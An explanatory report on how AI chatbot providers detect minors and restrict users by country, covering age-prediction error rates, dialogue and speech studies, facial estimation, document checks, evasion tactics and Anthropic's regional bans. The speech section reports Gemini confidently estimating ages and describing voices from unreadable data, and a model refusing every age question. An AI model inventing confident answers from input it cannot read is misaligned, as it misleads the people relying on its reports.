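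If *p* is the share of minors, *r* the share of minors the system catches and *f* the share of adults it wrongly flags, then the share of flagged accounts that belong to minors is *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*). When minors are rare, *f* has a large effect because it applies to nearly everyone. With 5 per cent minors and the same 90 per cent detection rate, a provider could wrongly flag only about 0.5 per cent of adults if it wanted nine out of ten flags to be correct. That is a tenth of the rate in the example.

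OpenAI's milder restriction makes mistakes on this scale easier to tolerate. Suppose one in ten of the 47,500 adults can't complete an age check or refuses to. Those 4,750 people can still use the teen version for tasks such as getting help with a spreadsheet. If the provider disables their accounts, as Anthropic does, they lose the service altogether, including any work they were doing with it.

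Anthropic probably also has a smaller share of minors among its users. It excludes them at sign-up, and Common Sense Media noted that relatively few teenagers report using Claude directly. If only 1 per cent of the accounts in the example belonged to minors, adults would hold 85 per cent of the suspended accounts. Anthropic therefore has two reasons to demand stronger evidence than OpenAI before acting. It could rely on users to state their age, but that would miss most teenagers who were careful not to reveal it.

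### Detecting minors from dialogue alone

When a third-party app such as a homework helper passes on its users' questions, the model's provider may have only the conversation from which to guess a user's age. In *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied how well a language model can recognise a minor from conversation alone.

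Researchers at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications divided the task into two decisions. The system first decides whether it should judge the speaker's age at all. It should do so only if the request concerns the age, school stage or risk of the speaker or another designated participant. A question about school policy isn't enough, and neither is a single mention of exams or parents, because plenty of adults talk about both. If the request passes this first check, the system then decides whether the speaker is likely to be under 18.

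For the second decision, Zhang and colleagues built a set of instructions and checks around Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model. The system must work out which person each clue describes, so that a father who talks about his daughter's homework isn't classed as a child. It must support its decision with short quotations from the dialogue. It can also compare the conversation with up to three similar labelled examples, but these can't override what the speaker said. If the evidence is insufficient, the system doesn't class the speaker as a minor.

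The researchers generated 8,328 Chinese dialogues to test it. Some were based on anonymised requests for emotional support, and others on school textbooks, university courses and professional exams. The researchers made the adults hard to distinguish from minors, for example by having them study for exams or describe troubles that teenagers also have. In the 1,665 dialogues they kept for the final test, half the speakers were minors, and no speaker directly stated an age or school stage.

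The table compares the full system with three simpler methods. The F1 score is high only if a method finds most minors and most of its flags are correct. The last column is calculated from the published scores.

| Method | Minors found | Flagged speakers who were minors | F1 | Adults misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese RoBERTa, a text classifier trained on the examples | 64% | 67% | 0.65 | about 31% |
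| Aegis-Guard, a safety classifier retrained for the task | 53% | 90% | 0.66 | about 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with a direct prompt | 88% | 83% | 0.86 | about 18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with the full system | 90% | 94% | 0.92 | about 6% |

The added structure hardly changed how many minors Gemini found, but it cut the share of adults the model mistook for minors by about two thirds. When the researchers removed the similar examples and other supporting context, the system found slightly more minors but mistook many more adults for minors.

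The 94 per cent in the third column would not apply to an ordinary chatbot, because half the speakers in the test were minors. If only 5 per cent were minors, the same error rates would mean that about 43 per cent of flagged speakers were minors. But the adults in the test were unusually hard to recognise, and real adults who talk about mortgages and pensions should be easier. Only a test on real conversations could show which of these opposing effects is larger.

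The system also makes errors when deciding whether a request calls for an age judgement. Zhang and colleagues tested this step separately on 192 requests that they had not used for development. After they improved the instructions, the system recognised about 86 per cent of the requests that called for one, up from about 72 per cent. If that rate and the 90 per cent detection rate both held in a real service, and the errors were independent, the service would find about 78 per cent of the minors it ought to find.

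People also find the task difficult. The researchers asked 50 adults to label 40 dialogues, chosen mostly for their difficulty, and the average participant got 73 per cent right. On the five most ambiguous dialogues, the average was 55 per cent, only slightly better than chance. Participants split evenly on two dialogues. A human reviewer may catch some of a classifier's mistakes, but some conversations don't contain enough information for anyone to judge.

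Zhang and colleagues advise against using their system on its own to trigger serious automated action, and recommend human review and appeals for uncertain cases. Under this advice, an automated guess is easier to justify for switching a user to a teen version than for suspending an account. OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems may perform better or worse than the one in the study, since they can use account activity as well as text.

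### Estimating age from speech

Young children often talk to a chatbot instead of typing, so a provider might try to recognise them by voice. OpenAI doesn't list the sound of a user's voice among the signals it uses to estimate age. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (Stewart, Kraus and colleagues, 2026) tested whether general-purpose models could recognise children this way.

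The researchers used recordings of 278 American children, all under 13. Some were 5- to 10-year-olds speaking to a voice assistant, and the rest were pupils aged about 8 to 11 in science lessons. They asked each model whether the speaker was over 13, whether the speaker was over 18, and how old the speaker was. They asked each question three times because a model can give different answers to the same recording.

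The three models that gave usable answers were Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-4o Audio Preview and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano Omni. Depending on the model and the type of recording, they judged the child to be over 13 in 2.5 to 42.5 per cent of their answers. The researchers had set 5 per cent as the highest acceptable rate for an age check, and only three of the twelve combinations of model and recording type met that standard. Gemini's estimates tended to rise with the child's real age, but on one set of scripted recordings they were wrong by 1.5 years on average. Guessing that every child was 7 would have given a smaller average error of 1.1 years.

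Transcripts gave the models less evidence of age than audio did. On 30-second recordings of the science pupils, Gemini judged the speaker to be over 13 in 11.6 per cent of its answers when it heard the audio, but in more than half when it read a transcript. A voice product that turns speech into text before passing it to a model therefore loses much of the evidence that the speaker is a child.

The three failures named in the study's title arose in different parts of the process. None produced an error message or changed the format of the answers.

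One error came from the software that the researchers used to send recordings to Gemini. The software encoded each recording twice, so Gemini received an unreadable string of characters instead of sound. Gemini still gave confident age estimates for most of the recordings and described the resonant voices of mature adults. It put the children's average age at 36.8, when the true average was 7.4. An update to the software changed the estimate for one 7-year-old from 48 to 7.

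OpenAI retired GPT-4o Audio Preview in May 2026 and replaced it with gpt-audio. The new model always refused to say whether a speaker was over 13 or over 18, and never gave an age. Stewart and colleagues couldn't establish whether it had received the recordings. A company that had tested its age check on the old model would have had to repeat the tests on the new one.

The remaining failure was inconsistency. In 3.2 per cent of paired answers, a model answered that a speaker was not over 13 but that the same speaker was over 18. Nemotron was especially inconsistent. On one set of recordings, it classified children as over 13 in 39.5 per cent of its yes-or-no answers but in only 8.9 per cent of its numerical estimates.

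A service that lets users repeat an age check until they pass would admit far more children than the error rate for a single check suggests. Across recordings with different kinds of background noise, Gemini judged children to be over 13 in only 6.1 per cent of its answers, but when the researchers asked about each child 27 times, 68 per cent of the children passed as over 13 at least once.

A reported error rate also depends on what the service does when a model refuses to answer. On short recordings of the science pupils, GPT-4o wrongly classified children as over 13 in 42.5 per cent of its valid answers. That rate would fall to 14.7 per cent if a service treated every user without a valid answer as a child, and rise to 80.1 per cent if it treated them as adults. OpenAI's policy of defaulting to the teen version is like treating a missing answer as a child's. It protects minors when the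 technology fails, but it would also put many adults in the teen version during a fault like the one with gpt-audio.

Requiring a model to give both a "yes" and an estimated age of at least 13 brought the error rate below 3 per cent in ten of the twelve combinations. This requirement is easy to add, but the study included no real adults, so it can't show how many of them the stricter rule would reject. A model that called everyone a child would have scored perfectly. Stewart and colleagues also tested no software designed to estimate age from speech, so their results give reason for caution about using general-purpose models for this task but don't show that voice is useless for judging age.

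### The privacy objection

A prediction system has to examine adults to find minors. If 5 per cent of a million users are minors, it profiles 950,000 adults to find at most 50,000 minors. People may discuss illness, debt and divorce with a chatbot, and the times they use it can show when they work and sleep. The provider already holds this information, but prediction uses it to estimate users' ages, which they may never have chosen to disclose.

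Zhang and colleagues warn that inferring sensitive facts from indirect language creates risks of misuse. They treat whether to judge a user's age as a separate decision, partly to avoid needless profiling. OpenAI applies age prediction much more widely. A narrower system than OpenAI's would intrude on fewer people, but it would also miss minors whose conversations never triggered a prediction.

Correcting a wrong prediction can intrude on privacy too. TechRadar quoted Reddit users who objected to providing a selfie. One understood OpenAI's reasons but wanted "a less invasive way". Some users suspected the company was preparing to demand identification from everyone.

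Before the system launched, OpenAI's chief executive responded to the privacy objection in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (Altman, 2025). He argued that conversations with AI deserve protection like that given to conversations with a doctor or lawyer, but he put teenagers' safety ahead of their privacy and freedom. He admitted that asking adults for identification in some cases would compromise their privacy, and called this "a worthy tradeoff".

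His argument is stronger for teenagers, who give up some privacy but gain some protection, than for adults, who give up privacy for the sake of other people's children. Asking this of adults can still be justified, as it is when a shop asks a young-looking adult for proof of age before selling alcohol. But that depends on how many children the system protects and how many adults it inconveniences, and OpenAI hasn't published either number.

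Users can opt out of OpenAI's age prediction only by verifying their age with a selfie or a document, and this option isn't available to every account. They can also email the company to object to how it uses their data for age prediction.

Still, prediction may be less intrusive than asking every user to prove their age. In the example with 5 per cent minors, the provider would ask 92,500 users for proof instead of a million.

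## Proving age with a face, a document or a parent

OpenAI uses Persona, and Anthropic uses Yoti, to check the ages of adults mistaken for minors. The two arrangements differ mainly in how much the AI company learns and how long Persona or Yoti keeps the evidence.

| | OpenAI and Persona | Anthropic and Yoti |
|---|---|---|
| What the user submits | A live selfie, a government document or both, depending on the country | A selfie, a photo of a document or an "over 18" attribute from Yoti's app, as the user prefers |
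| What the AI company receives | A date of birth or an age prediction | A pass or a fail |
| What the checker deletes | The selfie or document, within seven days | The selfie, document images and other personal data, as soon as it has checked the age |

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic receives the selfie or the document. OpenAI can use the date of birth to move a teenager's account to the adult version when the teenager turns 18. Anthropic needs only a pass or fail result to decide whether to reinstate an account.

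These are the companies' own descriptions. Anthropic says that independent auditors examine Yoti's data security. But in their review *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026), Lueks, Dreyer and two colleagues, all at German institutions, argue that outsiders usually can't verify such audits or the software behind them.

### Estimating age from a face

Developers train facial age estimation software on photographs of people whose ages are known. The software then estimates a person's age from a new photograph, and the checker compares the estimate with a cut-off. This doesn't require identifying the person, and the checker can delete the photograph straight away. Face recognition, by contrast, compares two photographs to decide whether they show the same person.

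The main independent test comes from NIST, the American government's standards institute. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) ran age estimation algorithms on about eleven million photographs from visa applications, arrests, border crossings and immigration offices. On a set of visa photographs that NIST had also used in 2014, the lowest average error was 3.1 years, down from 4.3.

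NIST keeps adding algorithms to its evaluation, and by August 2025 it had results for 33, including three from Yoti but none under Persona's name. On immigration office photographs of 18- to 24-year-olds, the average error ranged from 2.2 years for the best algorithm to 5.9 for the worst. Yoti's most recent entry at the time had an average error of 3.3 years.

An error of three years can easily put a 17-year-old on the wrong side of 18, though it hardly matters for a 40-year-old. The table shows how often an algorithm would misjudge people of different ages at three cut-offs if its average error were three years, it overestimated as often as it underestimated, and its errors followed a bell curve.

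| Real age | Cut-off of 18 | Cut-off of 21 | Cut-off of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 9% admitted | 2% admitted | under 0.1% admitted |
| 17½ | 45% admitted | 18% admitted | 2% admitted |
| 18½ | 45% rejected | 75% rejected | 96% rejected |
| 22 | 14% rejected | 40% rejected | 79% rejected |
| 30 | under 0.1% rejected | 1% rejected | 9% rejected |

With the cut-off at 18, the algorithm does little better than chance for people within six months of their 18th birthday. Raising the cut-off creates a safety buffer, as when a shop asks anyone who looks under 25 to prove they are 18. This keeps out most minors, but nearly all the youngest adults also fail and have to prove their age another way.

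NIST's measurements show the same pattern. These are the results for Yoti's algorithm on the immigration office photographs, averaged across both sexes and six regions of birth:

| Real age | Judged 25 or over | Judged 28 or over |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| 15 | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| 16 | 3.9% | 1.1% |
| 17 | 6.7% | 1.9% |
| 18 | 8.7% | 2.4% |
| 19 | 15.9% | 4.7% |
| 20 | 24.2% | 7.3% |

A face check that required an estimated age of at least 25 would admit about one in fifteen 17-year-olds and turn away 91 per cent of 18-year-olds and 76 per cent of 20-year-olds. It would turn away only about 9 per cent of adults aged 18 to 71, but that average gives every age equal weight. OpenAI and Anthropic send adults for a check when their accounts look young. If many of these adults really are young, far more than 9 per cent would fail. Neither company states on its help page what cut-off its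 checker applies to faces.

The choice of algorithm matters as much as the cut-off. At a cut-off of 25, the share of 17-year-olds accepted ranged from 1.9 per cent for the best algorithm to 52 per cent for the worst.

Averages also hide differences between groups. Yoti's algorithm judged about 12 per cent of 17-year-old girls born in East Asia to be 25 or over, compared with about 2 per cent of boys of the same age and region. For boys born in Eastern Europe, the figure was 0.6 per cent. A single cut-off therefore protects some minors much better than others.

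Photographs taken at home may produce worse results than these. Yoti's algorithm was off by an average of 3.3 years on the office photographs and 4.3 years on border photographs, which officials take with a webcam, often with poor contrast and the traveller's head turned. Glasses also affected most of the algorithms in NIST's original test.

The algorithms overestimate or underestimate some people's ages in almost every photograph. Hanaoka and colleagues tested them on nearly 2,000 self-portraits by Noah Kalina, an artist who has photographed himself daily since 2000. The algorithms overestimated his age in nearly all the photographs, often by around five years. An adult whose age is consistently underestimated could fail a face check however many times he tried. But the estimates also varied from day to day, so repeated attempts could help a minor whose estimates fall just below the cut-off.

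Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported that average errors and differences between groups were falling among the algorithms NIST added in May 2026. The German company Dermalog had the lowest false acceptance rate at a cut-off of 25, at 1.7 per cent. Biometric Update doesn't give the ages behind that figure, so it can't be compared directly with the results above. Yoti has also entered a newer algorithm, according to Biometric Update's *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance*.

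There is still no single best age-estimation algorithm. Singal (2026) found in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case* that the rankings change with the ages and groups tested, the image resolution and the cut-off. A company choosing an age checker for a chatbot should therefore look at results for 17- and 18-year-olds on ordinary selfies rather than an overall ranking.

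#### Australia's trial

Australia tested a wider range of methods before it barred under-16s from social media in December 2025. According to the Australian Government's *Albanese Government releases Age Assurance Technology Trial findings*, an independent trial assessed more than 60 technologies from 48 companies. The trial found that age assurance was practical, although no single method suited every purpose.

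The trial's report described a "grey zone" of two to three years on either side of an age limit, where estimates are least certain. It said the likelihood of a false decision "tends to zero outside a reasonable buffer", as quoted in Biometric Update's *Age assurance tech trial highlights providers for verification estimation*. Biometric Update inferred that a service for over-18s should probably set its cut-off at 21.

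NIST's figures suggest that a threshold of 21 is too low. Even at 22, Yoti's algorithm accepted 4.8 per cent of minors on a weighted measure covering ages 13 to 17, compared with 1.6 per cent at 25. Errors also don't decline with distance from the age limit as quickly as the trial's wording implies. The worst algorithm in NIST's test judged a quarter of 14-year-olds to be at least 25, although they are four years below the limit and well outside the grey zone.

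The two evaluations also had different results on fairness. The Free Speech Union of Australia, a campaign group, quotes the trial as finding "no substantial difference" in outcomes for First Nations people and other multicultural communities. NIST found large differences by sex and region of birth. Both findings could be right, because the two evaluations compared different groups.

### Checking a document

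A document check uses a recorded date of birth instead of an estimate. The user photographs a passport, driving licence or other identity card, and the checker calculates the holder's age from the date of birth shown. This is precise enough to distinguish someone who turned 18 yesterday from someone who will turn 18 tomorrow. The Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Part C* calls it a "high-assurance" method.

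A genuine document proves only that the person it was issued to is an adult, so the checker also needs evidence that the user is that person. When Persona asks for both a document and a selfie, it uses face recognition to compare them. For document checks, Anthropic's help page mentions only a photo of the document. Lueks and colleagues note that reading the chip in a modern passport or identity card gives a better guarantee than a photograph that the information is correct.

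Document checks exclude people without documents, including some homeless people and migrants. Lueks and colleagues cite an estimate that 11 per cent of American adults have no driving licence or similar photo identification. The figure is 60 per cent among 15- to 19-year-olds, though many of them are minors. The adults most likely to fail a face check because they look young are also less likely to have a document, which makes the document check a poor fallback.

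#### The Discord exposure

A document check also collects the user's name, full date of birth and photograph, although the company only needs to know whether the user is at least 18. OpenAI does let users cover the document's number before they upload it.

In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that an attacker had broken into the systems of a company that handled its customer service. About 70,000 users may have had photos of their government IDs exposed. These users had sent in the photos to appeal decisions about their age, much as an adult does after ChatGPT or Claude mistakes him for a minor.

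How much a thief can take depends on how long the checker keeps its documents. Suppose a checker receives 10,000 documents a day. A thief who copies the whole store gets about 70,000 documents if the checker keeps each one for seven days, and 3.65 million if it keeps them for a year. Deleting each document immediately would leave almost nothing to copy, so Yoti's stated practice is safer than Persona's in this respect. But an intruder who stayed in the system could still copy documents as they arrived.

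A specialist checker keeps the documents out of the AI company's own systems, but Discord's case shows that an outside company can be the weak point. If many companies use the same checker, a single breach puts all their users at risk.

### Proving only "over 18"

A reusable digital credential lets someone prove their age once and use the result many times. The user shows a document to an issuer, which might be a government, a bank or a specialist company. The issuer puts a signed statement of the user's age on their phone. When a service requires proof of age, the phone sends proof that the user is over 18.

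A user who has already proved their age in Yoti's app can share the "over 18" attribute from it, and Anthropic receives the same pass or fail result as it does after a selfie. The Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Part A* singled out Yoti's one-time and reusable tokens for combining little effort with high assurance.

Lueks and colleagues set out three requirements for a credential that protects privacy. It should reveal only the fact requested, so that an AI company learns that a user is over 18 but not their name or birthday. The issuer should not be able to find out where the user presents it. A bank that issues credentials, for example, should not learn which of its customers visit a gambling site. Finally, a service should not be able to use the proofs to recognise the same person on different visits.

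A zero-knowledge proof can meet all three requirements. The phone proves mathematically that it holds a validly signed credential, without revealing the credential. In a simpler design, the phone receives a batch of numbered vouchers and uses each one once. A service can't link two visits by the same person, because the numbers differ, but the issuer may still be able to trace a voucher to the person who received it. Anthropic doesn't explain on its help page whether Yoti can tell where someone has used the attribute.

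Credentials still require a document check, but people go through it less often. Someone who uses ten age-restricted services might upload a passport once instead of ten times, leaving fewer copies to steal. For adults who already have a suitable credential, using it is clearly better than sending a document to Persona or Yoti. However, the technology is harder to build, and the European Union's pilot of a small age-proof wallet in five member states doesn't yet guarantee that uses of a credential can't be linked.

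### Relying on a parent

A parent can establish a child's age without a face scan or a passport. The parent sets up the child's phone, enters an age or chooses which apps to allow, and can set the phone to require permission for anything else. The phone or app store may send the AI company an age category, or the phone may block the app and send nothing. No outside age checker holds a selfie or document that it would later have to delete.

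Getting a parent's consent over the internet is harder. A company would have to identify the child, find out who the legal parents are, confirm that one of them is present and then ask for permission. Many countries don't record the relationship between parent and child on ordinary identity documents. OpenAI's linked accounts don't solve this, because they require the teenager's agreement but not proof that the other person is a parent.

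Parental controls can work well when parents set them up, and can stop a child from installing a VPN, but many parents don't set them up. Lueks and colleagues cite an American survey from 2025 in which about 47 per cent of parents made full use of the controls on their children's smartphones. In a 2023 survey, 60 per cent of parents who didn't use controls said they trusted their children to make good decisions, so better settings menus won't change those parents' minds.

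Controls can also fail to change behaviour. An internal Meta study of 1,000 teenagers and their parents found that supervision tools had little measurable effect on compulsive social media use. The finding may not apply to chatbots, and it concerns overuse more than access, but it is a reason to doubt that time limits alone would keep a teenager from becoming dependent on a chatbot.

Requiring parental permission can also harm a teenager who needs help their parents would disapprove of. A gay teenager with hostile parents, for example, may have good reasons to ask a chatbot for advice without the parents knowing.

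### How minors get past the checks

There is much less evidence on evasion than on accuracy. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published how many minors pass its face or document check. Common Sense Media's testers opened Claude accounts with false birthdays, but that test covered only sign-up and doesn't show how often teenagers pass the later Yoti check. NIST's false acceptance rates don't measure evasion either, because Hanaoka and colleagues did not test disguises, cosmetics or attempts to deceive the camera.

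Most of the other evidence concerns social media and adult sites. Lueks and colleagues report that laws requiring age checks lead to surges in VPN use, particularly among minors who are good with technology. They also cite a fall in visits to pornographic sites in Britain after age checks became compulsory. Neither change shows how many minors got past the checks, because many adults use VPNs to avoid showing identification, and a site's traffic can fall because adults stay away or because the checks are working.

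Faking a location with a VPN is probably less useful for getting past a chatbot's age check than a pornographic site's. An adult site may demand proof of age only from visitors in countries whose laws require it, and let everyone else watch without an account. OpenAI looks for minors among ChatGPT accounts in many countries using the account's history, which a VPN doesn't erase. A VPN could be more useful if a company gave New Yorkers a separate version of its chatbot to comply with the state's new law.

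Minors who get help from an adult are harder to stop. An older friend can pass the check for a teenager, or a parent can hand over their own phone or account. A passport check prevents this no better than a face scan, because a real adult has passed it. Most services store the result, so it can last for months or years. A service could ask for a new check at every visit, but that would annoy adults and collect more data about them.

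Lueks and colleagues think only continuous monitoring of behaviour might reveal that someone else is using an account. OpenAI's age prediction could do this, but it stops once an account is verified, so it would not detect a teenager using an adult's verified account. OpenAI could resume its predictions after verification and act only on very strong evidence, but it would then have to keep profiling people who had already proved their age.

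Some teenagers have reportedly fooled face checks with photographs of older people or AI-generated faces. Requiring a live selfie is meant to make this harder. Without tests of Persona's and Yoti's defences, nobody outside the companies can say how often these tricks work.

### Which method to prefer

Lueks and colleagues compare the methods by how effective they are, what side effects they have and how readily the public accepts them. Side effects include lost privacy, bias and the exclusion of people who can't complete a check. The researchers' ratings are:

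| Method | Effectiveness | Side effects | Public acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age verification, such as a document check | High | High | High |
| Age estimation, such as a face scan | Low to medium | Medium to high | Low |
| Age prediction from behaviour | Low to medium | Medium to high | Low |
| Parental controls | High if parents enable them | Low | Medium |

The "high" acceptance of document checks needs qualifying, because people seem more willing to support age checks than to take them. In a 2023 British poll, 78 per cent of adults agreed that pornographic sites should check ages. But in another British poll in 2025, only 37 per cent were willing to show proof of age for social media, and 19 per cent for dating apps. These questions didn't cover chatbots, and people may feel differently about them.

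It is also unclear whether people prefer showing a document to having their face scanned. Lueks and colleagues cite a 2024 Australian study in which 38 per cent of adults were comfortable sharing a face scan or voice print and two-thirds were comfortable showing an official identity card. But elsewhere they say the same study found that people were more comfortable with a face scan than with handing over a document. The study showed more clearly that people of all ages were most comfortable with tokens that confirm an age and disclose nothing else.

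The researchers recommend parental controls first, then checks that run entirely on the user's device, then credentials with strong privacy protections. They advise against sending users to an outside checker at the moment they want access, because the checker typically learns which service each person is using. OpenAI and Anthropic both send some users to outside checkers in this way.

They argue that minors can get around intrusive and unintrusive checks about equally well, so a service should choose a slightly less reliable method that does much less harm. This is persuasive for borrowed accounts, which get a minor past a passport check as easily as a face scan. It is weaker for teenagers who have no adult to help them. A 17-year-old acting alone might pass a face scan, but would need a forged or borrowed document to pass a document check, and a face match makes a borrowed one harder to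 use.

Age checks on the user's own device look like a good compromise for chatbots. A phone could estimate its owner's age or read a passport chip, then send the AI company only the result "over 18", so there would be no outside store of documents to steal. But the AI company would have to rely on the phone's result, and Apple and Google would gain more control over who can use other companies' services.

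## Excluding users by country, nationality and ownership

A passport is good evidence of its holder's age, but it doesn't show where the holder is. A provider that excludes users by country has to choose whether to judge them by where they are, where they live, their citizenship, or who owns the company they work for. For most people, all four lead to the same result. But a Russian programmer might live in New Zealand, be visiting his parents in Moscow, and work for a Singaporean firm with a Chinese parent company. His home is in a supported country, but he is in an unsupported one and his employer's owner is in another.

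| Fact | Usual evidence | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Where the user is | Network address | A VPN makes the user appear to be in another country |
| Where the user lives | Payment card, billing address, residence permit | People keep old cards after they move, and a friend abroad can pay |
| Citizenship | Passport, some national identity cards | People with two nationalities can choose which passport to show |
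| Who owns the company | Company registers, shareholder records | A register may name only the direct owner, which may itself belong to someone else |

A network address is the easiest of these to check, because every request carries one and databases match addresses to countries. It gives no information about the other three facts. A bank card usually identifies the country of the issuing bank, which is a reasonable clue to where someone lives, though a poor one for a recent emigrant.

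Ownership takes the most work to establish. Suppose a company in Beijing owns 60 per cent of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60 per cent of a software firm in Dublin. Multiplying the two stakes gives the Beijing company only 36 per cent of the Dublin firm, but it controls the firm because it can normally outvote the other shareholders at both levels. A provider that checked only the Irish shareholder records would see a Singaporean owner.

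### Anthropic's rules on countries and owners

Anthropic's terms already barred people in unsupported regions when the company added its ownership rule in September 2025. Anthropic argued that the law in countries such as China can compel a company to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, wherever it operates and whatever its staff prefer. It also feared that companies subject to such laws would use Claude to build products for foreign militaries, or to improve their own models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to copy its abilities.

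An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule would affect revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). The Decoder, also citing the Financial Times, named ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba among the companies the rule could affect.

If the concern is legal compulsion, control is a better test than location, because a Chinese company that opens an office in Singapore is still subject to Chinese law. The 50 per cent ownership threshold is cruder, since a Chinese investor with 49 per cent of a company and the right to choose its chief executive may have more influence than one who holds 51 per cent but takes no part in running it. Anthropic's wording could also exclude the first company, because it covers control in general and gives majority ownership as one form of it, but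 an outsider would struggle to discover such an arrangement.

On 8 October 2026 Anthropic announced a new version of its usage policy, to take effect on 12 November, and clarified its regional rules at the same time. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes to the usage policy as clarifications of existing rules. The regional rules exclude:

- people who are physically in an unsupported region
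- companies registered or headquartered there, and their employees, even those who work in a supported country
- companies elsewhere that people or organisations in unsupported regions control or mostly own.

In *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026) ("Anthropic has tightened the rules on access to Claude for companies from Russia"), the Russian business newspaper Kommersant reported a new ban on Russian companies that applied regardless of their employees' citizenship or location. The ban covered the Claude app, the programming tool Claude Code, the API, cloud platforms and resellers. Kommersant linked the tightening to Anthropic's planned stock market listing and its need to remove revenue from customers who break its regional rules, though the newspaper acknowledged that Anthropic called the change a clarification in its documents.

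The independent Russian outlet Meduza disputed that the ban was new. Its article *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) compared the May and November versions of Anthropic's country list and found them identical. However, the wording on owners seems more explicit than in 2025. Anthropic's example then was a firm owned by companies headquartered in unsupported regions, while the 2026 rule also counts individual owners.

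Summaries of the rule differ in a way that could affect emigrants. EconoTimes describes the excluded owners as people or organisations *in* unsupported regions, while Meduza describes them as *from* those regions. A Russian who has moved to Auckland and owns a design studio there would be eligible under the first description but might not be under the second.

The rule on employees will be hard to enforce. A German who works in Berlin for a Moscow bank connects from Germany, pays with a German card and holds a German passport. Anthropic would usually learn who employs him only if he used a work email address or mentioned the bank in a conversation. Anthropic has more leverage over business customers, because its commercial terms require them to comply with the regional policy. That gives Anthropic grounds to act against a company that hides its owners, but doesn't help Anthropic find such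 a company.

### How OpenAI and Google compare

OpenAI also relies on a published list of countries, and Google offers its Gemini app and API only in listed countries and territories. Neither appears to publish a majority-ownership test like Anthropic's.

OpenAI has instead increased its scrutiny of intermediaries. The screening it began on 20 November 2026 covers model routers and AI gateways, which let a customer reach several companies' models through one connection, EconoTimes reported. This screening concerns users OpenAI can't see because they connect through another company, whereas Anthropic's ownership rule excludes customers whose location is genuine but whose owners it distrusts. A provider worried about Chinese access would probably want both measures.

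### Claude's identity verification

Anthropic began asking some users to prove their identity in April 2026. Under a revised privacy policy, in force from 8 July, people on the Free, Pro and Max plans might have to provide a government document and biometric data. Techzine (2026) noted that the policy didn't apply to business subscriptions and didn't specify what would trigger a check. Anthropic's help page is only slightly more specific, mentioning access to certain capabilities, routine "platform integrity checks" and other safety and compliance measures. According to EconoTimes, unauthorised resale of Claude can also trigger a check.

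Anthropic uses Persona for identity checks and Yoti for age checks. Persona accepts an original passport, driving licence or national identity card from most countries. It rejects scans, photocopies, digital driving licences, temporary paper documents and student cards. Someone verifying an organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number.

Anthropic can learn far more from these checks than from Yoti's pass or fail result. Persona stores the identity documents and selfies on its own systems, but Anthropic decides how long Persona keeps them and can view the records when necessary, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic says it doesn't copy the images or use them to train its models.

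The documents establish who someone is, but the regional rules depend on where that person is and who owns the company. A driving licence may suggest where its holder lives, but a passport usually shows only nationality and place of birth. A company's registration number can be looked up in a register, but the register may not name the company's ultimate owners.

### The suspended passport holders

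Reports of suspensions came in two waves. The first began on 1 October 2026, when users in Russia started reporting that Anthropic had closed their accounts. According to *Пользователи ИИ от Claude в России пожаловались на блокировку аккаунтов* ("Users of Claude's AI in Russia complained of blocked accounts"), a 2026 report by The Moscow Times' Russian service, Anthropic's letters cited suspicious signals. Those who lost access included Roman Maresov, who runs e-commerce at the Russian technology company Yandex, and a user who had paid $200 a month for more than a year. Jin (2026) noted in *Anthropic массово блокирует аккаунты Claude за VPN* ("Anthropic is blocking Claude accounts en masse over VPNs") that Anthropic had announced no change of policy. No change was needed to close the accounts, because people in Russia were already ineligible.

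The later complaints came from people who said they lived elsewhere. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned* (2026) described a Russian citizen living in New Zealand on a four-year visa who used Claude for work. When asked to verify his identity, he uploaded his Russian passport, and Anthropic immediately suspended his account, two days after charging him for his subscription. People with Russian documents in Georgia and Armenia told similar stories. One user said he could still export his old conversations but not start new ones, and that his appeal had failed.

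Chinese passport holders reported more varied results. EconoTimes described one subscriber whose passport passed the check but who later lost access. Another passed on 31 October, faced a second review on 12 November and then lost the account. Others passed and kept using Claude. Some people who were asked for a second document couldn't change the document type they had selected, and some reached support pages that kept redirecting them.

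Anthropic has confirmed that it runs identity checks through Persona and may close an account afterwards. Everything else about these cases comes from the users themselves, including their nationality, where they live and what happened after they uploaded a passport. Meduza also reported on a letter published by a user in Georgia, in which Anthropic cited "a large number of signals" and said that its staff had reviewed them. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) cautioned that nobody had authenticated the letter and that no independently verified evidence showed nationality alone had caused the suspensions. Anthropic had not commented on the complaints when Meduza reported them, and by 12 November it had released no totals for checks or closures.

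The published policy doesn't mention citizenship. One possible explanation is that Anthropic, or an automated system it uses, treats a Russian passport as evidence that its holder lives in Russia unless something else shows otherwise. This would fit Meduza's report that the bans also affected people outside Russia who had no residence permit elsewhere. It would also be a crude method. For example, if Anthropic checked 1,000 Russian passport holders whose accounts looked suspicious and 800 were in Russia, banning all 1,000 would exclude 200 people whom the published policy allows.

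Another explanation is that the passport was only one of several signals. Anthropic doesn't check everyone, so these users may already have looked suspicious, perhaps because they had used Claude during a visit to Moscow or still paid with a Russian card. Some Chinese passport holders passed, which is some evidence for this explanation, because China is also unsupported and a ban on passports from unsupported countries would have excluded them. But Anthropic might treat the two nationalities differently, and a few posts aren't enough to tell.

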